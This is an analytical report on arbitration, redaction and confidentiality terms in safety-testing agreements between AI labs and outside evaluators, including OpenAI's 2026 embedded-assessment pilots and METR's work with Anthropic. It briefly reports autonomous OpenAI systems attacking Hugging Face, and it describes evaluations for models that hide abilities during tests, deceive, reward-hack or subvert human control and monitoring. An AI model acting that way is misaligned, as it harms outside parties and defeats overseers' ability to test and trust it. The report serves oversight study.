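# Private arbitration of safety-testing agreements between AI labs and outside evaluators, and what its confidentiality costs the public

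## Safety commitments, evaluation agreements and how arbitration works

Companies that build the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, let some outside organisations test those models or review how the company handles safety. These companies are called frontier developers, or labs, and the outside organisations are called evaluators (OpenAI uses the term assessors). A lab and an evaluator work under a private contract, the evaluation agreement, which sets what the evaluator may see, what it must keep secret, what it may publish and what happens when the two disagree. One way to settle disagreements is arbitration, in which both sides agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling as binding instead of going to court. Most of the process happens out of public view, which is awkward here because outside testing is meant in large part to inform people outside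 the lab.

### Why labs use outside evaluators

A lab knows more about its own model than anyone else, and it also has the most to gain from a reassuring test result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information would not fix this, since many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that, as in financial auditing, an independent party examine the non-public material and publish a conclusion outsiders can rely on, so that companies are not "checking their own homework".

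Labs also have their own reasons to use outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes evaluators confirming a lab's work by re-running its tests, reviewing the tests' design or checking the argument from the results to the safety claim. A test is worth repeating if, for instance, the lab reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous capability threshold. Evaluators may also choose their own methods, such as trying to break the model's safeguards as an attacker would. Labs sometimes bring in evaluators for expertise they lack, particularly in specialised or classified fields.

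All of this depends on things the lab controls. Repeating a test may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum concedes that this is often difficult. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. A reader with only the public material cannot tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

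Two contract terms matter most for the public. A redaction right lets the lab remove non-public information from an evaluator's report before publication. A right to disclose limits on the evaluation lets the evaluator tell readers that the lab refused access or cut text, and how that affects the conclusions. Readers who know that a passage is missing can then decide how much less to trust the rest of the report.

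### Pledge, contract and statute

A safety commitment is a lab's promise about testing, safeguards or outside review. Its legal force depends on the form the lab gave it, which is often less binding than the wording suggests.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from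 all three and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

Six of the industry's most important companies signed the White House Accord, which promises outside auditors in writing. But the accord specifies no enforcer or penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start".

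Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Under the layer about external auditors, for example, a lab could hire an auditor, show it one model for a fortnight, forbid it to publish anything and send its report to the board committee, and it would be hard to argue that the lab had broken its word. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation of this kind needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns more generally that treating voluntary commitments as a permanent solution leads to years of promises with no enforceable accountability. Londono (2026), however, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier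 AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and some leading AI companies a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves other questions of governance open.

The six signatures probably do not amount to a contract among the signatories. A contract requires that the parties intend legal consequences and that the terms be definite enough for a court to apply. "Voluntary" and "morally binding" both suggest that the signatories did not intend legal consequences, and "independent external auditor", without further detail, gives a court little to measure performance against.

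A pledge can still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can pursue a company whose public statements deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue over statements that misled them. But these claims belong to regulators and investors and concern deception, so they don't give an evaluator access to the lab.

A statute binds a lab whether or not the lab agrees, and normally specifies who enforces it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As signed, it requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but not to hire any.

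A lab enters a contract by choice, as it does a pledge, but once it has signed, the other party can demand performance or compensation. Arbitration requires that signature, because arbitrators get their authority only from the parties' agreement. An evaluator therefore cannot arbitrate an unwritten pledge, however plainly the lab made it, though it might have an argument in court if it spent money relying on the pledge.

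### Who can enforce an evaluation agreement

The parties to an evaluation agreement are the lab and the evaluator, not the public, even when the report is written for the public. Outsiders to a contract generally cannot sue to enforce it, but American law makes an exception for an intended third-party beneficiary, meaning someone the parties meant to benefit and whose right to sue is consistent with their agreement. Someone who only happens to gain from the contract is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue.

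California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, sets a demanding test. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the state's supreme court asked whether the outsider would in fact benefit from the contract, whether providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the contracting parties, and whether a suit by the outsider would fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Knowing that an outsider would benefit is not enough to show a motivating purpose. An employee had sued her employer's payroll company, alleging that it had miscalculated her wages. She failed to show a motivating purpose because, the court reasoned, the employer had hired the company for its own convenience, although the workers obviously depended on the sums being right.

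A member of the public who sued over a suppressed safety report would get much the same answer. The lab could argue that it hired the evaluator to check the lab's work and that any benefit to the public was incidental. A contract that expressly promised the public a report would support a stronger claim, but drafters can usually block such a claim with a standard clause saying that only the parties may enforce the agreement.

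Evaluators have mixed incentives to enforce their agreements. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. That dependence also affects enforcement, because an evaluator that wins its arbitration but loses the lab's cooperation on the next model may end up worse off. However, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, which gives labs some reason not to drive an evaluator away. It is hard to know how these pressures balance out. If only the evaluator can use the arbitration clause and it would rather keep quiet, the clause doesn't help the public, however well drafted it is.

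### Arbitration, step by step

Labs already use arbitration with people other than evaluators. OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* covers everyone who applies for a job there, and applicants accept it by submitting their application. An evaluation agreement would differ from this employment document in many details, but the document describes most stages of an arbitration with unusual precision.

Arbitration starts with a written clause in which the parties agree to use it. OpenAI's agreement for job applicants sends covered disputes to a single arbitrator for a final and binding decision under the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute that requires American courts to uphold such clauses. If one side goes to court anyway, the other can ask the judge to halt the case in favour of arbitration. The scope of the clause determines which disputes must be arbitrated. OpenAI's covers nearly everything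 that could arise from an application or a job, including trade secrets and whistleblowing, and it lets the arbitrator rather than a court settle most arguments about whether the clause is valid or applies. It also leaves applicants free to report to government agencies. If the clause in an evaluation agreement covered only unpaid fees, a dispute over publication would fall outside it.

Many contracts include an escalation clause, which sends a disagreement up through named people or committees, usually inside the lab, before arbitration. Escalation can clear up a misunderstanding quickly and cheaply, but it does not provide a neutral decision-maker.

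The party with the complaint gives notice by sending a written demand that identifies its claims, the facts behind them and the remedy it wants. Under OpenAI's agreement, a 30-day cooling-off period follows, in which either side can insist on an informal settlement meeting. If they hold one, arbitrator selection starts 30 days after the meeting ends. A month or two of delay, tolerable in a wage dispute, could use up most of the time in which a safety report on a model about to launch would have been useful.

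For that reason, parties often need a temporary order before the case itself begins. OpenAI's agreement lets either side ask a court for one on limited grounds, such as that the award might otherwise come too late to have any effect. Under some arbitration rules, the institution can also appoint an emergency arbitrator within days to order temporary measures until the full tribunal is in place.

**Appointment.** OpenAI and the applicant first try to agree on an arbitrator, if necessary by exchanging lists of at least five candidates each. If that fails, JAMS, a private company that administers arbitrations, sends both sides a list of seven. Each side has ten days to strike the names it finds unacceptable. If several remain, the parties take turns striking names until one is left, with a coin toss deciding who goes first. The person chosen must disclose anything that could raise justifiable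 doubts about their impartiality, including past dealings with either side. OpenAI's agreement also requires the arbitrator to be an experienced employment lawyer or a retired judge. A lab and an evaluator could require a different qualification, such as an understanding of how model testing works. This is one of the attractions of arbitration over a court, where the parties can't choose their judge. But the pool of people who know the field and have no ties to any lab may be small.

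Arbitration usually gives each side less access to the other's evidence than American litigation does. In an OpenAI arbitration, each party may question up to three factual witnesses under oath before the hearing, along with the other side's experts. It may also request documents and ask up to ten written questions. Anything more requires the arbitrator's permission or the other side's consent. Limits like these would probably hurt an evaluator more than a lab, because if the complaint is that the lab withheld access, the lab holds nearly all the evidence about what it withheld.

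**The hearing.** The parties call witnesses, cross-examine them and argue the law, much as they would in a trial without a jury, but in a meeting room or on a video call. Some cases end before a hearing. OpenAI's agreement lets either side ask the arbitrator to decide a claim early, under the standards federal courts apply to such requests.

The arbitrators' binding decision is called an award. OpenAI's agreement requires a written opinion with the factual and legal basis, and allows any remedy that the law would give that party. An evaluator that is kept from publishing a paragraph loses very little money, so damages would be small, and a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars could simply pay them and keep the paragraph unpublished. The evaluator needs an order requiring the lab to restore the paragraph or grant access. Arbitration would therefore lose most of its value for the evaluator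 if the clause allowed the tribunal to award only money.

OpenAI's agreement also provides that an award in one employee's case has no binding effect in any other employee's case. If evaluation agreements worked the same way, each evaluator would have to win the same point separately, perhaps without knowing that another had already won it.

**Confirmation.** An arbitrator cannot enforce an award. If the loser does not comply, the winner has a year under the Federal Arbitration Act to ask a court to confirm the award. Confirmation turns the award into a judgment that the court can enforce like any other, including by holding the loser in contempt. It may also put the award on the public record.

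**Setting an award aside.** The losing party has three months to ask a court to cancel an award. The Federal Arbitration Act allows this on only a few grounds: corruption or fraud, evident partiality by the arbitrator, serious procedural misconduct such as refusing to hear material evidence, and a decision that exceeds the powers the parties gave the arbitrator. An ordinary mistake of law is not one of them. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the parties cannot add grounds by contract.

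The lack of any real appeal is a serious risk for both sides of an evaluation agreement. The tribunal could read the redaction right too broadly, which would hurt the evaluator, or too narrowly, which would hurt the lab. The lab's loss may be harder to undo, because nobody can unpublish a description of how to get round a model's safeguards. A cautious lab might resist arbitration for this reason alone, even if it had no wish to hide bad results.

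### Privacy, confidentiality and expert determination

Private arbitration keeps outsiders out of the hearing, but the parties can still reveal what happened there unless they have a duty of confidentiality. People often call arbitration "confidential" when they mean only that it is private. An evaluator that wins may tell a journalist so, unless a confidentiality duty covers the outcome, in which case announcing the win is itself a breach. The source and scope of this duty depend on the contract, the arbitration rules and the law that governs the case.

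The evaluation agreement will normally contain its own secrecy terms, separate from any secrecy in the arbitration, which protect the lab's technical information whether or not a dispute arises. Even if the lab and the evaluator agreed to publish every award, these terms could still keep the details of the model secret. An evaluator who was free to discuss the arbitration might therefore still have to leave out the fact the dispute was about.

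Some disagreements do not need a tribunal. In an expert determination, the parties give a narrow technical question to a specialist. The process is much lighter, often with no hearing and no exchange of evidence beyond written submissions. Company sales routinely use this method, with an accountant settling the final price. In *Penton Business Media v. Informa* (2018), a Delaware court considered a contract that had an accounting firm act "as an expert and not as an arbitrator". The court held that this wording limited the firm to the specific factual dispute and left legal questions to the court. In AI testing, the technical question might be whether a given passage would help someone defeat a safeguard, which a security specialist could probably answer in days. An arbitrator or a judge should decide whether the contract entitled the lab to delete the passage anyway, because that is a question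 of interpretation.

### What is known about labs and evaluators

The job-applicant agreement shows that OpenAI is willing to arbitrate with individuals on terms it drafted itself. This is weak evidence about evaluators, which are organisations and may negotiate their terms. There is also a selection effect, because OpenAI has to show applicants the clause for them to accept it but can keep a negotiated contract private.

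OpenAI and Anthropic have each published some of their terms for evaluators, but Brundage and colleagues describe the usual route to non-public information as bespoke contracts "with terms rarely visible to the public". An arbitration under one of those contracts would leave few traces. Outsiders could not attend, and the parties might have to keep it confidential. No court file would exist unless somebody applied to confirm the award or set it aside, and a lab that lost might comply without going to court. The lack of a published clause or a reported case would therefore be weak evidence that labs and evaluators do not arbitrate, or have not agreed to.

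Whether they should depends on two questions. The first is whether arbitration can enforce the terms, so that a lab that cuts too much from a report or withholds promised access receives a binding order soon enough to matter. The second is whether the secrecy of the process cancels that benefit. For example, an evaluator could win the right to publish a paragraph the lab had cut, but still be barred from ever disclosing that the lab had tried to remove it.

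## OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) ends with excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test models before release. The excerpts, which OpenAI calls illustrative, cover publication and confidentiality. They contain no clause on disputes, so they do not show whether the agreements provide for arbitration or which state's law governs them.

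Evaluators got substantial access in exchange for signing. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, outside testers worked with early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which sometimes contains signs of deception that don't appear in the answer. OpenAI offers all its evaluators money or free computing, which some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

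### The 2025 excerpts, clause by clause

The publication clause lets the evaluator (the "Supplier" in the contract) make non-commercial use of its work for research, academic publication and teaching. The evaluator needs advance written permission to disclose OpenAI's confidential information, and must submit the text for "review and approval in writing" before it publishes or discloses anything.

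The approval requirement is the strictest of these because it applies even to a paper with nothing confidential in it. Contracts often provide that a party may not unreasonably withhold consent, or that silence after a set number of days counts as consent, but the published clause includes neither provision. OpenAI says elsewhere in the post that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those grounds are sensible and fairly narrow, but the clause doesn't limit OpenAI to them.

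The definition of confidential information is also very broad. In the publication clause, it covers the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date, and any work the evaluator produced using that model. An evaluator could wait for the launch to publish, but the definition also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots" of a model. An evaluator that tests early may have worked on a snapshot that is never released. Read literally, the definition keeps results from that snapshot confidential after the launch, even if the released model behaves identically.

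A separate confidentiality clause also covers any information about OpenAI that the evaluator obtains during the work, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. A finding therefore becomes OpenAI's confidential information as soon as the evaluator writes it down, even if it reveals nothing about how OpenAI built the model. Because the terms are confidential too, the evaluator can't tell readers what power OpenAI had over the published text, except by citing wording that OpenAI has made public. The clause doesn't cover information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that a third party rightfully passed on.

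The last excerpt restricts evaluators less. It uses the terms "Receiving Party" and "Researcher" where the others use "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different form of agreement, which may never have applied to some evaluators. The duty of secrecy ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. Research based on the publicly available version of a model is exempt. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. But after two years OpenAI will usually have replaced the model, and the finding will be mostly of historical interest.

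### How an arbitrator would apply these terms

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model hides some of its abilities during tests, and OpenAI declines to approve the evaluator's draft report. In arbitration, the evaluator would have to identify a promise that OpenAI broke. The published clauses don't contain one, because they give OpenAI the right to decide whether to approve the text.

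If the evaluator publishes anyway, OpenAI becomes the claimant and has an easy case, because it needs to show only that the contract required written approval and the evaluator didn't have it. It could ask for an order to take the text down, perhaps from an emergency arbitrator within days. Under terms like these, the speed and binding force of arbitration would mostly help OpenAI keep the evaluator quiet.

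The evaluator could invoke the duty of good faith, which American law implies in every contract and to which courts pay particular attention where one side has discretion over the other's rights. Refusing approval just to bury a bad result looks like a breach of that duty. However, in *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), the California Supreme Court concluded that the implied duty cannot forbid what the contract expressly permits. If California law applied, the evaluator would have to persuade the arbitrator that a right to approve does not include a right to refuse for any reason. That is arguable, but relying on it would be unwise because a court would almost never overturn the arbitrator's decision.

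OpenAI does approve some reports for publication. It lists reports on its models by the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, all of which appeared after its review. This is good evidence that the approval clause isn't a blanket ban, but little evidence of how often OpenAI refuses. An evaluator whose draft OpenAI had rejected could hardly announce the rejection, because both the draft and the terms would be confidential.

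### What OpenAI asked METR to remove

Two cases give some idea of how the review affects a text. Both involve METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and controllable frontier models are.

In 2025, as OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it asked outside reviewers to check its method for determining whether a malicious user could retrain the model to a dangerous level in biology or hacking. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered five of the urgent ones implemented. In the sixth, which it considered only partly addressed, METR asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached "High" capability, the level that OpenAI defines as dangerous in its safety framework. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share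 them.

METR did this work under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the text. A footnote describes one material edit. METR had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company treats the content of such drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

The edit was modest, but the comparison was in the passage on the criteria for "High" capability, where METR still had concerns. A change between drafts might have helped readers see how OpenAI had responded to the criticism, or it might have been trivial, and outsiders can't tell which. Either way, OpenAI was probably entitled to the edit under terms like the published ones, so METR would have gained nothing by arbitrating.

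METR's GPT-5 report went through a similar review. When a reader asked what had been cut, Lucas Sato of METR listed some details and wording from the "assurance checklist" (facts about the model's development that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm), some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. He wrote that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone. METR has an interest in saying so, but the list is specific, and nothing on it looks like a suppressed finding.

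Sato also said the review was acceptable because the report was public and "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". This implies that METR might not accept the same review for a document meant as formal oversight. OpenAI's November 2026 arrangements are closer to formal oversight.

In both cases, readers know about the cuts because OpenAI let METR mention them. The published excerpts don't give evaluators the right to mention cuts, but by late 2026 at least two evaluators had obtained that right by agreement.

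### The four pilots

In July 2026 autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, discusses the attack in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators would have to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

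OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles give labs time to fix problems before publication and let labs request redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team is to investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened while OpenAI used the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

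METR's assignment is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR would set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a test of the systems that monitor models for misbehaviour.

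Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that a lab has considered buying is an unusual choice of outside assessor.

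Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has given the most detailed public account of its terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting credit for a task by cheating). They can use a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI, and can read raw chains of thought, a large number of transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for more access and approves which Transluce employees may come. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and desks.

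### Redactions, staff conversations and internal models

The evaluator's position on publication is clearly better than in the 2025 excerpts. Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI sees the text in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. The published 2025 clause let OpenAI withhold approval of the whole document.

It is less clear what happens if Transluce refuses a request. Transluce's summary could mean that OpenAI can make redactions on its own authority or only that it can ask for them, and the first right would be much more valuable to OpenAI. The signed agreement presumably specifies which right OpenAI has. If it doesn't, an arbitrator would have to decide, and the outcome of most redaction disputes would depend on that decision.

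Apollo's terms include a limit that an arbitrator could enforce. In the summary Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". A breach would be hard to prove, however, because most unfavourable findings from inside a lab will rest on confidential material. OpenAI could cite confidentiality, and Apollo would have to show that this was a pretext.

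A separate rule covers what OpenAI staff tell Apollo in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It must either establish the fact independently or get a formal attestation, which is a statement from OpenAI that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

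There is a decent case for the rule, since engineers misremember things and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. But the rule also lets the lab decide whether its own employees' testimony counts. OpenAI could decline to attest to something true and embarrassing, and the reader would learn only that some statement on some subject had not been confirmed.

The tightest restriction in Transluce's agreement bans publishing results about internal-only models. It applies without any request or review, and an arbitrator would have little choice but to enforce it. OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep quiet about models it hasn't released, but the public knows least about these models, and Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived its testers and the released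 ones did not, its public report could cover only the released ones and would probably reassure readers.

The right to disclose limits partly helps here. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also disclose if redactions "meaningfully impacted" those conclusions. Apollo Research calls its own version of this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

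Readers still don't learn what OpenAI removed. If an evaluator complained about the ban on disclosing internal-only results only when those results were alarming, the complaint would reveal that they were, and OpenAI could call it a breach. A careful evaluator would have to use the same neutral sentence whether the results were good or bad, which makes the sentence less informative.

Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe its working conditions. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. A shared format should make it easier to compare one pilot with another, or with METR's work inside Anthropic. AEF-1 binds a lab only if a contract adopts it. Such a contract would give an arbitrator a written benchmark for deciding whether access was adequate, which is otherwise a vague question.

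### From a contact person to a board committee

Transluce also describes how it handles disagreements with OpenAI over access, redactions or other conditions. It first takes the matter to its contact person at OpenAI, who may resolve it immediately, for example by explaining why a paragraph is sensitive or agreeing that it isn't. If that fails, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the OpenAI company. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce mentions no arbitrator and no deadline for any step, which could matter a great deal in a six-week pilot.

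The committee is more independent than it was. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four leading members. He left that September, when OpenAI turned it into an oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. OpenAI then described it as having authority, together with the full board, to delay a model's release until safety concerns are addressed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, notes that the restructuring agreements let the committee require the company to reduce risks. The company must also consider only its mission, not profit, when it makes safety and security decisions.

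In some ways the committee is better than an arbitrator. It will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including those on internal-only models, and can act on a model if the findings are alarming. An arbitrator could only decide the contract dispute, so it might order OpenAI to restore a paragraph about a dangerous model but would have no say over the model.

The committee is far from neutral in disputes between OpenAI and an evaluator, though. OpenAI and Transluce did not choose its members jointly, as they would an arbitrator. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that grades the company harshly, all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Any other director on the committee therefore helps to run the company whose redactions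 are in dispute. An arbitrator with that connection would almost certainly have to step down.

Calling the committee an arbitrator would not solve this. In *Graham v. Scissor-Tail* (1981), a standard union contract made the musicians' union the arbitrator of a dispute between a concert promoter and a musician's company. The California Supreme Court refused to hold the promoter to that term because it thought a decision-maker so closely allied with one side fell below the minimum level of integrity that arbitration requires. Transluce negotiated its terms, so the comparison isn't exact, but a clause making the committee's decision final would invite the same objection.

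The committee's decision also lacks the legal force of an arbitration award. If the committee sided with Transluce and the executives ignored the decision, Transluce could not ask a court to confirm it. The directors would have to use their power to make the company comply. If the committee sided with OpenAI, Transluce could presumably still sue for breach of contract unless the agreement rules that out, though most small nonprofits would hesitate to sue.

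### The September pledge and the October dismissals

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised on social media that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had already announced a similar programme. Although Altman's promise was fairly clear, an evaluator would struggle to enforce it. Once an evaluator has signed an agreement that defines its access, an arbitrator will apply those terms, and such contracts usually state that they replace anything the parties said beforehand.

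Early the next month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with METR. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI had an understandable reason to act. A lab can't open its systems to evaluators if employees can bypass the confidentiality terms of an evaluation agreement and decide for themselves what to share.

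In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. They do not believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which had no precedent. OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during that work, and he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. They write that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives as it went on, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

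The letter also responds to other stories about the dismissals. It says Wang was authorised to access an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the news site The Information, and say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them a rumoured allegation about a board-level memo.

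The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak and colleagues do not deny that information went to METR, which could hardly have investigated without any. They deny that sharing it broke the rules of the time. Who is right depends on what those internal rules allowed that summer, and outsiders have no good way to find out. A neutral decision-maker could examine the rules, but perhaps not in public: if the three had accepted OpenAI's arbitration agreement for job applicants, a claim over their dismissal could go to private arbitration. (Whistleblower law may protect some disclosures whatever the contract provides.)

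The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access. OpenAI did not end that work, and METR is one of the four assessors. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Apollo's rules on staff conversations do set a limit, although probably not the one the three would have chosen.

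### How far the pilots fall short

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) collected the main complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She considers these conversations important because they show evaluators their blind spots. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly.

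OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said that assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

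The evaluators don't claim to have employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it gets internal information that outside evaluators have generally not had. It plans to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI brought in credible partners voluntarily, and he thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, but he says they do not satisfy Altman's pledge. On the published terms that seems right, because an employee does not usually need the company's permission each time an unlisted colleague wants to talk.

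By early December, one of the assessors, Apollo, was publicly complaining about its access. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed at an attempt to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access insufficient to assess the claims that Apollo was supposed to examine. Apollo had already described the pilot's terms as below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

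Apollo might not win an arbitration over this. OpenAI had publicly promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data. If the signed agreement uses the same words, OpenAI can argue that it was entitled to choose what to share. Apollo's best argument would be that the agreement lists four claims for it to assess, and that nobody can assess whether models misbehaved during internal use by looking at one part of one model's training. An arbitrator might well accept that, but would then have to decide how much access is enough, with little guidance from the contract.

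Meinke's post put pressure on OpenAI within days and cost almost nothing. The talks were still going on when Faisal reported the dispute. If the agreement had required confidential arbitration of the disagreement, the post might have been a breach of contract.

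## METR's work inside Anthropic in 2026

Apollo complained about OpenAI on social media. METR has quarrelled less openly with Anthropic, but has written far more about how the relationship works, including what Anthropic cut from METR's reports. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is probably the best-documented case so far of an evaluator reporting to the public on material that a lab wants to keep secret.

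METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude entirely under nondisclosure agreements, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, and had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. The post also asks readers not to call that work an audit.

### The four-company pilot

In February and March 2026 METR studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report on all four.

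None of the companies had the right to approve that public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits and additions in response to their comments. This was a clear improvement on the approval clause that OpenAI published in 2025.

METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the release of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding, the public would not have known. This term has a practical justification, because METR was asking competitors to share sensitive information through a new process, and a company that would look guilty for leaving might have refused to join. But a report written on these terms covers only the companies that chose to stay, which could make the industry look better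 than it is.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls that judgment subjective. It admits that the companies removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims, and that the report does not mark these redactions.

METR also writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with the labs, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. One result was the silent exit, and another was "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

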